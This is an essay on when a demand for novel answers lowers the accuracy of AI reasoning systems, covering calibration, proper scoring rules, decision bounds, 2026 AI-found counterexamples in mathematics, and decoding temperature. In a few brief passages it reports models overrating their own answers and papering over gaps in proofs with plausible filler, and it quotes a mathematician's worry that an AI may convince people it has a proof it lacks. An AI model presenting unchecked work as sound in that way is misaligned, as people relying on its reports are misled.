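# When the demand for novelty conflicts with accuracy in AI reasoning systems

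## What counts as the best-supported answer, and what counts as new

Novelty pressure is any instruction, training reward or sampling setting that favours an AI system's answers for being new. People apply it for good reasons, since a brainstorming tool that gives everyone the same ideas is not much use. But it can also lead a system to pass over the best-supported answer, which is the one most likely to be true given the evidence the system has. How often novelty and accuracy conflict depends heavily on what "new" means.

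Suppose someone asks a language model why the Earth has seasons. The plain answer is that the Earth's axis is tilted by about 23 degrees, so each hemisphere gets a higher Sun and longer days for half of the year. If the person asks again and adds "give me an original answer", the model could satisfy the instruction by saying that the Earth bows to the Sun, first with one hemisphere and then with the other, which is roughly the old explanation in new words. It could also satisfy the instruction by saying that the oceans cause the seasons by storing heat for six months and then releasing it. Oceans do store heat, and the idea sounds new, but this explanation of the seasons is false.

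The example is invented, but test results hint at the same thing. *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025) compared ordinary prompts with prompts that explicitly asked for creative content, on tasks that have correct solutions. Most models' creativity scores rose, but the score of QwQ-32B, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, fell. The paper suggests that the instruction may have led the model away from accurate solutions. Since this is only one model and the cause is a guess, the result shows little more than that the worry is reasonable.

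### Probabilities of words and probabilities of answers

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole reply: a first token at 0.5 followed by a second at 0.8 makes 0.4 for the pair. But that is the probability of a string of text, and "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same answer in them. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore add up all the strings that mean the same thing:

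P(answer) = the sum of P(reply) over every reply that gives that answer

Nobody can list every reply a model could give, so they drew 50 replies to each question, reduced each to a short answer, and counted how often each answer appeared. If 35 of the 50 amount to "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

Suppose 48 of 50 plain replies attribute the seasons to the tilt of Earth's axis. If a request for originality varies the wording but 48 replies still give the tilt as the cause, the request has moved probability among wordings of the same answer, and accuracy has not suffered. If only 30 still give the tilt and the rest cite oceans or sunspots, the request has moved probability to other answers and changed the stated fact.

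A model's confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given 70% confidence turn out right about 70% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on mathematics and trivia questions and found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. They explain that a model with 70% confidence on questions where it is right 60% of the time could lower its training loss by giving its top answer slightly less probability, and training tends to find such easy improvements. This argument covers models that learn by prediction. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training on human preferences or other rewards, and many models with such training were overconfident. Long reasoning before the answer also worsened calibration. Base models that reasoned through school mathematics were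 *under*confident, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of their answers.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports results for six open models on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. The study also found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own reply than when a user supplies the same answer. The difference averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence. A model may therefore be overconfident when it judges its own original idea.

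The best-supported answer is the one that the available evidence, including any documents in the prompt, most strongly supports. A badly calibrated model can put most of its probability on a different answer. The best-supported answer can also be false. If all the available evidence points to the wrong suspect, that suspect is the best-supported answer until more evidence turns up.

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no support. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) uses a narrower definition, a fluent but incorrect answer, and checks for it by comparing replies with the listed answers of trivia benchmarks. A made-up date that happens to be right is a hallucination under the first definition, because it has no support, but it passes the trivia test.

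### Scoring a stated probability

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried about weather forecasters who "played the system", because the effect of a forecast on one's score is often easier to analyse than the weather. His remedy, now the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 70% for rain scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. (Brier's original formula adds the same amount again for "no rain", so his own figures are twice as large.)

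The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. For the same 70% forecast, it is ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not. The two scores differ most on rash forecasts. Someone who gives 1% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. Their logarithmic score is −4.6, and it falls without limit as the forecast approaches zero.

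Both are proper scoring rules. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the term, a rule is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's real belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. It is easy to check for the Brier score. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports p can expect a score of

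0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²

A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 and reports 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21. Reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 raises it to 0.25. The increase is the square of the difference between the reported probability and the believed one, so reporting too high or too low by the same amount adds the same penalty.

Many sensible-looking scores fail this test. The linear score is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely and reports probability p, the expected score is 0.3 + 0.4p, so the best move is to report certainty. The zero-one score, which only checks whether the top answer was right, is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 51% and 99% get the same score. Ordinary benchmark accuracy is a score of this kind. *Proper scoring rules for estimation*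 (2025) traces how researchers in the 1970s developed the theory into a general way to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

Brier's worked example has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, where lower is better. Repeating a climate average of 20% would have scored 0.44, and repeating 30%, the exact share of rainy occasions, would have scored 0.42. If the climate average is the reference answer, the forecaster did much better by repeatedly departing from it, because the departures tracked the rain. The formula doesn't reward novelty itself, and Brier points out that a forecaster with no skill does best by sticking to the climate probabilities.

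Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery treat the goal of forecasting as making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated. These scores don't favour a timid or conventional answer over a bold one that the evidence supports.

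### New compared with what?

Novelty is how far an answer differs from a stated reference answer or set of answers. Without a reference, the word "new" has no definite meaning. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityPrism*, ran 17 models through eight creativity tasks and found that the measures of novelty hardly agreed with each other. Two of the measures had a correlation of −0.25. One measured jumps in meaning between neighbouring sentences of a story, and the other counted coding solutions that differ from known ones. The researchers attribute the disagreement to novelty requiring a comparison with something outside the output, which was different for each task.

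Whether an answer is new depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a certain central bank will cut interest rates in March. This is new to a user who has never thought about the question. If two analysts have already argued for the same figure, it is not new to the published literature. It is also 25 points above a forecasting crowd's estimate of 35%, which is a large difference. But if the model gives 60% nearly every time it is asked, the answer is not new relative to its usual response. None of these comparisons bears on whether 60% is right.

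Philosophers distinguish ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, calls the first kind of novelty psychological and the second historical. Her example is a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The idea is new to the girl but four centuries old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) makes the same point with Newton, whose calculus was new to him even if Leibniz had developed it first.

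Researchers who measure novelty in models must also choose what to compare a reply with, and whether to compare words or content. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compares the word sequences in a reply with those in an outside pool of ordinary replies, and an exact copy scores zero. By that measure, the bowing Earth and the heat-storing oceans could both score as very new. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) converts the reply and the documents in the model's training data into numerical summaries of their meaning, then measures the distance from the reply to the nearest document. This is an improvement because it should rate the bowing Earth as mostly familiar, but it still doesn't separate discoveries from mistakes, since both may lie far from anything in the training data.

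### Diversity, surprise, creativity and contrarianism

People often use several other words as if they meant novelty. One is diversity, which is how far the answers in a set differ from one another, so a single answer has none. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word examples of everyday categories and scored each answer by how improbable it was among the other models' answers. A model that says gouda when the rest say cheddar gets a higher score, and each extra bit means the answer is half as likely among the rest. The census measures diversity separately, as the number of distinct answers divided by the number of samples. A model that always says gouda is therefore novel but not diverse, while one that varies its answers among popular cheeses can be diverse without being very novel. Both models answer correctly, because a question with many right answers can allow novelty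 without any loss of accuracy.

An answer is surprising when it has low probability under a stated belief. In the census, surprise coincides with novelty because the reference is a whole distribution of answers. Elsewhere, an answer can be new without being surprising. If someone bets on heads and the coin lands tails, the result differs from the bet but is hardly surprising. Surprise doesn't indicate diversity either. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) describes two sets of continuations. One set, for a story about a restaurant owner with a careless cook, was diverse but began with the predictable continuation in which the owner fires the cook. The other set had five paraphrases of one idea, that Harry scored the winning point, but its first continuation was more surprising, as measured by a model, than the first in the restaurant set.

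The standard definition of creativity in psychology requires a product to be both new and valuable, and Boden adds that it must be surprising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Kant's remark that "there can be original nonsense" as an early version of the value condition. The philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reject that condition. They hold that an elaborate torture device could still be creative even if it killed its victims too quickly to serve its purpose. I doubt this dispute matters much for factual questions, because anyone who wants an explanation of the seasons mainly wants a true one.

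Asking a model to be creative, in the standard sense, therefore still requires it to get the facts right, while asking only for something original does not.

Contrarianism is departing from the reference answer without evidence that justifies the departure. The same claim can therefore be contrarian from one person and not from another, depending on the evidence each has. Someone who declared on a hunch in 1970 that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers would have been contrarian, though correct. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren said much the same in the 1980s, against the medical consensus, they were not being contrarian, because they had biopsies and cultures that made theirs the best-supported answer.

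### Four test cases

A true, well-supported fact can still be new to the user. For example, the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, in the middle of the northern winter. This will surprise many users, but it is standard in astronomy textbooks. A model that knows more than the user can therefore tell them something new without being less accurate. The fact must also be relevant to the question. The Earth's distance from the Sun in January does not explain the seasons, and a model that offers it as the explanation has made an ordinary mistake.

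A new proof of a known theorem uses a new method but doesn't require a new conclusion. In one of the tasks they use, Hou and colleagues give a model a mathematics problem along with known human solutions, and credit a solution as novel only if it is correct and absent from the human set. An unfamiliar method may well fail more often than a familiar one, but a reader can check the proof step by step.

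*A fresh metaphor for an accepted fact* may be literally false (the Earth does not bow) while the claim behind it is true. How fresh it is depends on the reader and the setting. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) notes that a metaphor may seem novel in an academic text and conventional in fiction, and it finds only a moderate correlation between how improbable a metaphor is to a language model and how novel people judge it to be. A metaphor can also mislead. "The Earth bows to the Sun, first with one hemisphere and then with the other" suggests that the Earth's axis swings back and forth over the year, but the axis points in almost the same direction throughout the orbit. A reader who takes the metaphor at face value would form a false belief, so the new framing has also added new content.

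An answer might confidently deny an accepted fact: "The tilt is a myth. We have summer when the Earth is closer to the Sun." This is very new compared with the literature and a model's usual reply, but not to a user who has always believed it, as many people have. It is contrarian, and from a model it would also be a hallucination. The evidence plainly contradicts it, since the two hemispheres have opposite seasons at the same distance from the Sun, and the Earth is closest to the Sun in January. A system that put 99% on this explanation and 1% on the tilt would score −4.6, as in the rain example.

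Of the four, only the denial has to give up the best-supported answer to be new. It is novel in content, or what it asserts about the world, and when the reference answer is also the best-supported one, any rival answer to the same question must be less probable. A new framing or method does not change what is asserted, as long as the metaphor does not mislead and the proof is valid.

Asking a new question also leaves the best-supported answer to the original one unchanged, because each question has its own best-supported answer. Instead of asking again why there are seasons, someone could ask why the hottest weather tends to come weeks after the longest day. Much of the answer is that the oceans store heat and warm up slowly.

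## Why a preference for new answers can lower accuracy: the argument and its objections

The argument that novelty pressure lowers accuracy has four premises:

1. The system's top answer is the one most likely to be true.
2. The user wants a single answer.
3. Novelty earns credit whether or not the answer is true.
4. The credit is large enough to change which answer the system gives.

If all four premises hold, the system swaps its top answer for one that is less likely to be true, so over many questions it will be right less often. The logic is hard to fault, but the premises don't always hold. They hold when someone asks for the maximum safe dose of a drug, but not when a novelist asks for ten plots, and they may not hold when a scientist suspects that the textbook is wrong.

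### How much weight it takes to change the answer

Suppose a system gives each candidate answer the score

score = P + w × N

where P is the probability that the answer is true, N is its novelty on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on novelty. A user who types "be original" doesn't supply a value for w, so for most systems the formula is only a model of how they behave. Developers who add an originality bonus to a training reward do choose a weight.

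A question might have a familiar answer (P = 0.70, N = 0.1) and an unusual one (P = 0.20, N = 0.8). The familiar answer scores 0.70 + 0.1w and the unusual one scores 0.20 + 0.8w. They tie when 0.7w = 0.50, so the unusual answer scores higher once w exceeds about 0.71. That weight is heavy, because it makes full novelty worth about 71% as much as truth.

If the novelty values stay the same but the question is harder, so that the familiar answer has a probability of 0.40 and the unusual one 0.35, the scores tie when 0.7w = 0.05. The choice therefore changes at a weight of about 0.07, a tenth of the earlier weight. In general, the weight at which the choice changes is the gap in probability divided by the gap in novelty. A mild preference for novelty will therefore change the answers to questions on which the evidence is nearly balanced, but not to well-settled ones.

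If half of a system's questions are like the clear one and half are like the close one, its accuracy depends on w as follows:

| Weight on novelty | Accuracy on clear questions | Accuracy on close questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 35% | 52.5% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 35% | 27.5% |

The small weight costs little, and there is a general reason for this. The unusual answer wins only if its score is at least as high as the top answer's, which after rearranging gives

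P(top) − P(unusual) ≤ w × (N(unusual) − N(top))

For a calibrated system, the left side is the accuracy lost on that question, so the loss on a flipped question can't exceed w times the difference in novelty. With w = 0.1 and a novelty difference of 0.7, the system can lose at most 7 percentage points, and it loses 5 on the close question. Because novelty runs from 0 to 1, the loss also can't exceed w itself, so a weight of 0.02 lowers accuracy by at most 2 percentage points and does little more than break ties.

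If the top answer is also the newer one, the right side of the inequality is negative and no flip can happen. A system with fresh laboratory data might give 0.70 to an answer that the literature rejects, and a bonus for departing from the literature would then push it towards the answer it should give anyway. Novelty pressure does harm only when the best-supported answer is the more familiar one. This is probably usual for factual questions, because people tend to repeat answers that have held up.

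### What happens when the probabilities are noisy

The bound relies on the system's probabilities being right, and it can fail badly when they aren't. Suppose a familiar answer has a 0.40 chance of being true, and the system estimates this correctly. Ten unusual answers each have a 0.05 chance of being true, but the system's estimates for these are noisy. It estimates 0 three times in four and 0.20 one time in four, which averages to the correct 0.05.

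Suppose w is 0.3 and the novelty values stay the same. The familiar answer scores 0.40 + 0.03 = 0.43. An unusual answer would score only 0.05 + 0.24 = 0.29 at its true probability, but one that the system has overestimated scores 0.20 + 0.24 = 0.44 and wins. If the errors are independent, the chance that the system overestimates at least one of the ten unusual answers is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Accuracy falls from 40% to about 7%. Each question on which an unusual answer wins loses 35 points of expected accuracy, which exceeds the supposed limit of 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 points.

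The cause is selection. The system doesn't pick an unusual answer at random. It picks the one with the highest score, and among answers that are equally new, that is the one whose probability it has overestimated most. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The correct bound has extra terms for the errors:

accuracy lost ≤ w × novelty difference + overestimate of the chosen answer + underestimate of the top answer

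In the example, this gives 0.21 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.36, just above the actual loss. Noise alone would not have caused a loss here, because an estimate of 0.20 doesn't beat 0.40 without the novelty credit. The credit raises the scores of unusual answers enough that an estimation error can put one of them first.

Generating more candidates makes this worse. With a single unusual answer, the system would have been wrong a quarter of the time instead of 94% of the time. A model that brainstorms a hundred hypotheses and keeps the most striking of those that seem plausible is making the same kind of selection from many more candidates, and it may judge plausibility poorly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own reply, which is one reason to expect a model to overrate its own ideas, at least when it weighs them against someone else's.

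### Are creativity and factuality fundamentally at odds?

So far the conflict depends on the question, the weight and the quality of the probabilities. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, make a much stronger claim, that creativity and factuality are "fundamentally at odds" when a language model generates text. They express it as an equation:

A + αC = κ

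Here A is how often the model's output matches the truth, C is a measure of diversity, novelty or originality, α is a positive number and κ is the model's total capacity. If κ is fixed, any rise in C lowers A by α times that amount. With α = 0.5, for example, raising C by 0.2 lowers A by 0.1.

The trade-off follows from the equation only because it is built into it. Mohsin and colleagues present the fixed sum as a natural framework and then differentiate it. They don't derive it from how models work, so anyone who doubted the trade-off would also doubt the equation.

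The equation also assumes that every model is exactly at its limit. If the sum could instead be *at most* κ, a model could improve in both accuracy and creativity. For example, with κ = 1 and α = 0.5, it could go from an accuracy of 0.6 and a creativity of 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.6. The equation also needs κ to stay the same through whatever change raised the creativity, but more training or better source documents could plausibly raise κ. Finally, the paper uses α in two ways. In the equation, α is the accuracy lost per unit of creativity, which would be a property of the model. The paper also describes α as a property of the task, low for medical diagnosis and high for fiction. Read literally, this would mean that creativity reduces accuracy most in fiction, where a false statement does no harm.

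Mohsin and colleagues also draw on the idea that improvisation requires hallucination. They argue that a model that produced only text from its training data would never hallucinate but would never produce anything new either. However, their own paper reports that 2–3% of the claims in common web scrapes are demonstrably false, so a model could repeat its training data faithfully and still be wrong. New text can also be true. For example, hardly any pair of twelve-digit numbers has ever appeared in print with its product, so a model that multiplies such a pair correctly almost always writes something both new and true.

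The paper's theorems about hallucination concern a different matter. One theorem takes any list of models that a computer could enumerate and constructs a set of "correct" answers such that each model gets at least one wrong. For each model on the list, it picks one question and defines the correct answer as something other than the model's output. This also works on a model that only recites textbooks, so the theorem can't show that creativity is to blame.

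Mohsin and colleagues concede that varied output doesn't reduce correctness where many continuations are valid, as in creative writing. They argue more plausibly that models have no explicit way to separate two kinds of uncertainty. The next word may be uncertain because the model lacks a fact, or because many words would be suitable. A setting that makes unlikely words more probable everywhere will help when many words are suitable, but produce fabrications when the model lacks a fact. That is a real problem, but it comes from applying one setting to every question.

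### When the accepted view is wrong

One objection to treating the familiar answer as the most likely to be true is that experts have often been wrong. AI systems provided two good examples in 2026, both in mathematics.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős showed that a suitably scaled grid does slightly better, with about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that this would happen with even the best arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved this. The proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit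 distance problem* (2026) gives δ = 0.014.

Mathematicians had good reasons to believe Erdős. Nobody had substantially beaten his grid in 80 years. Morrison also points out, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, that a matching limit had been proved for typical alternative ways of measuring distance. Nine mathematicians checked, shortened and discussed the new result in Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. One of them, Timothy Gowers, writes that he had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. He had thought it unlikely to be false, and he believes most others did too.

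Before May 2026, then, "the conjecture is probably true" was the best-supported answer, but the conjecture was false. A system biased toward denying accepted views would have got it right. But the model didn't reach its answer that way. OpenAI ran a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and its announcement mentions no request for originality. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* describes the model looking for both a proof and a counterexample, and dropping one construction after another.

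One of the discarded ideas starts with ten arrows of length one, pointing in different directions, and marks the endpoint of every possible sum of them. This gives 1,024 points and 5,120 pairs at distance one, because adding or removing any one arrow moves a point by exactly one unit. A plain square grid of 1,024 points has only 1,984 such pairs. For very large numbers of points, though, Erdős's scaled grid has more pairs than the arrow construction, so the model dropped the idea. It eventually replaced the whole-number coordinates behind Erdős's grid with more complicated number systems.

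Sawin explains that people had missed this because the natural way to generalise the grid, taking more and more points from one richer number system, gives exactly Erdős's bound whichever system one picks. Nothing in that result suggests that a sequence of increasingly complicated systems would do better. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* adds that the mathematical tools were not new, although this use of them seems to be. The disproof therefore reached a highly novel result by much less novel methods.

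Gowers notes that an AI system has the resources to try hard to prove statements that seem unlikely to be true. These attempts don't make it less accurate if it asserts only what it has checked. Suppose a system takes on 100 conjectures, each with a 95% chance of being true. If it declares all of them false, it will be wrong about 95 times. If it instead looks for counterexamples to all 100 and reports only those that survive a check, it will report about five at most and be right every time. Both approaches pursue unpopular ideas, but the second doesn't give up a best-supported answer, because a valid counterexample makes "false" the best-supported answer.

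This only works if the check is reliable and someone is willing to do it. The nine mathematicians could state a complete argument in a few pages. Victor Wang, one of them, says a longer argument might have been harder to verify because people would have been less willing to spend time on the details. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, warns that the success doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. She thinks that in many cases it will be easier for an AI to convince people it has a proof than to find one.

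#### The Jacobian conjecture

The second result was even easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller put in its general form in 1939, concerns polynomial maps, rules that move each point in space to a new position using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space near a point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes space around any point. According to the conjecture, another polynomial map can then always undo it.

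In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Tao (2026) explains it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check part of this by hand. The map's third coordinate is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. At (0, 0, −1/4) every term is zero. At (1, −3/2, 13/2) it is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is also zero.

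The map was hard to find. Tao points out that the determinant is constant only if all its coefficients other than the constant term are zero, and 1,329 of them could have been non-zero. A general polynomial of the map's degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so he concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find the map. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* cites a mathematician who says that finding it took more than a one-line prompt.

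Verifying the counterexample took hours. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it in the proof checker Isabelle, and others published checks in another proof checker, Lean, on the day of the announcement. These programs accept a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, so it makes no difference how odd the conclusion is or who proposed it.

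Without such a check, errors in a proof can go unnoticed. According to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, many people claimed to have proved the conjecture, including the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, but each proof contained a subtle error. In Roytburg (2026), *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes a similar weakness in language models, which he says tend to bridge gaps in long proofs with plausible-sounding filler. Proofs that are long or poorly written are also harder for people to check. In August 2026 Alpöge announced another result, about the six-dimensional sphere, with a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid complained to Quanta Magazine that it was poorly written.

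The Jacobian case is a weaker example of a mistaken consensus, because mathematicians may never have agreed about the conjecture. The evidence for this is thin and comes from a model. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post, describes asking Claude, a few days after the announcement, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Claude replied that opinion was divided, and objected to the question because it knew of no counterexample.

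That reply was false but reasonable given the information the model had. The conjecture had been open since 1939, false alarms were common, and the user gave no formula to check. If the user had included the map, the best-supported answer would have changed. Without it, a model that answered "the conjecture is false" to sound original would have been contrarian and correct by luck.

Both cases show that a system can find something new and true by exploring ideas it considers improbable, but they give no reason to assert those ideas before there is evidence for them. Some questions can't be checked quickly, such as whether a new drug will work or who will win an election. Until the trial results are reported or the votes are counted, the system can rely only on its probabilities. If those are calibrated, a system that rejects answers it considers 95% likely will be wrong in 95% of those cases.

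Mathematics also suggests a reply to the premise that novelty earns credit whether or not the answer is true, because the credit can depend on passing the check. If the novelty bonus counts only when the answer is true, the flip point in the clear question above rises from about 0.71 to about 5.6, and an answer that is certainly false earns no bonus.

### When many people ask, or many answers are useful

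People often want several options to look through, contrary to the premise that the user wants a single answer. Even when each person does want one answer, a group may be better off if its members don't all get the same one.

In *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, Luo, King and colleagues study "search quests", such as looking for a wedding dress or a research topic, in which the person doesn't know exactly what they want at first and has to learn what is available. A language model will give the person a better list than they could write alone, but everyone else who asks a similar question gets roughly the same list.

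To measure this, Luo and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 for five interesting battlefields in world history, and repeated the request 1,000 times. The 5,000 answers included only 19 different battlefields. All were in Europe or America, and most were famous, such as Waterloo and Gettysburg. The researchers then added a random noun to the start of the prompt and began each sentence of the reply with three random letters. For a request about history books, for example, the letters "Pas" led to "Pasta and the silk road". With these changes, the model named 1,307 battlefields, including many in Africa and Asia.

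The nudged battlefields scored 0.98 for relevance, against 1.00 for the ordinary ones, but relevance is a looser test than truth. Luo and colleagues correct the grammar of the nudged replies but leave out a fact-checking step, because a model asked to correct facts in unconventional replies tends to turn them back into conventional ones. This suggests that a model checking its own facts may mistake unfamiliar claims for false ones, which would make it harder to get replies that are both varied and true.

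In another test, Luo and colleagues ran 100 open-ended prompts five times each and counted how often all five answers were distinct ideas. This happened for 15% of the prompts with the model's ordinary replies, 82% with human answers, and 95% with the nudged replies. Newer models also gave narrower answers than older ones. They attribute this narrowing to developers competing on benchmarks with one correct answer, which concentrates a model's probability on fewer replies.

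Asking a different model may not help much. Luo and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025), which found that different models give strikingly similar replies to open-ended requests. They also cite *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026), which found that models' answers on standard creativity tests resemble one another more than people's answers do. Luo and colleagues saw the effect in one of their own classes too. Some students who had not spoken to each other handed in excellent essays with almost identical arguments, which left the class as a whole with fewer ideas. These students had all used language models to help with their outlines.

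#### What a group gains, and what it pays

Sameness can also lower a group's accuracy. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If the three always agree, the majority is right only 70% of the time, no better than one model alone.

This argument supports using models that reason differently, but it gives little support to using models that disagree on purpose. If making the three models independent lowers each one's accuracy to 60%, the majority is right about 65% of the time, which is worse than a single copy of the original. The break-even point is an individual accuracy of about 64%, so independence helps the group here only if it lowers each model's accuracy by less than about six points.

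The earlier close question, with answers at 0.40 and 0.35, shows a different tradeoff. Suppose ten engineers are looking for the cause of a fault, and the two likeliest causes have these probabilities. If a model gives all ten the likelier cause, there is a 40% chance that all of them are right and a 60% chance that all are wrong. If it gives five of them the other cause, the expected number who are right falls from 4 to 3.75, but the chance that at least one is right rises from 40% to 75%. The split is clearly better if the engineers can test their ideas and share the results, but slightly worse if each has to act alone on the advice.

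Philosophers of science have studied this trade-off in research communities. Philip Kitcher, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), pointed out that a community can do badly if every scientist sensibly works on the most promising approach. In an invented example, ten scientists working on the best approach have a 60% chance of success. If two of them switch to a much less promising one, the remaining eight have a 58% chance and the two who switched have a 16% chance. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works rises to about 65%.

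Kitcher argues that ambition can produce this split. If everyone on an approach has an equal chance of getting the credit when it succeeds, each of the original ten has a 6% chance of getting it. After the split, each of the two on the long shot has an 8% chance, so switching improved their chances. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens made the related argument that science's custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first helps spread scientists across approaches in a way that benefits society.

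Effort on the unit distance problem seems to have been poorly divided between trying to prove the conjecture and trying to disprove it. Thomas Bloom, who co-wrote the paper by Alon and colleagues, thinks most human effort probably went into proving the conjecture, since Erdős always maintained it was true. Wood believes a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample if it had spent as much time looking for one as its members spent studying the AI's. But until the AI's proof appeared, nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group.

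Scientists in these models can divide their work without changing their beliefs. The two scientists on the long shot can agree with the other eight that it will probably fail. An AI system could similarly try different approaches in separate runs while reporting honest probabilities in each. It could also answer the engineers with "probably the valve (40%), but the pump is nearly as likely (35%)", which gives them variety without presenting the less likely cause as the best answer.

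Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) models how a community can lose the variety it needs. Scientists choose between two treatments, try the one they think is better and share their results with some of their colleagues. If the better treatment does badly at first by chance and everyone sees those results, they may all drop it, and no new data will correct the mistake. If results spread more slowly, a few scientists keep testing the treatment and can eventually persuade the others.

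Zollman's historical example is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers gave up on the idea until Marshall and Warren revived it in the 1980s. In Zollman's simulations, stubbornness could protect a good idea much as slow communication could, because scientists with strong opinions kept testing what others had abandoned. But scientists who were both stubborn and poorly connected did worse, because many kept using the inferior treatment long after the evidence should have settled the question.

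## Randomness and diversity in how a model picks its words

A simple way to get varied answers from one model is to make its choice of words more random. Decoding, the procedure that turns the model's next-token probabilities into text, controls how often less likely tokens appear. Changing the decoding does not change the model itself, unlike retraining it or steering its internal activations.

### Temperature and truncation

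Suppose a model gives three candidates for the next token probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random, so the second token comes up one time in five. A setting called temperature (T) adjusts how strongly the draw favours the leading token:

new probability = p^(1/T) / (the sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the three probabilities become 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.54. Dividing each by 0.54 gives the top token a probability of about 0.91.

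| Temperature | Top token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Near zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. At very high temperatures every token becomes almost equally likely, including the tens of thousands that would make no sense. Truncation methods therefore discard the least probable tokens before the draw:

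- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2 it keeps the first two.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At 0.9 it also keeps the first two, since 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9.
- Min-p keeps every token that is at least a given fraction as probable as the top one. At 0.3 the threshold is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so it keeps only the top token.

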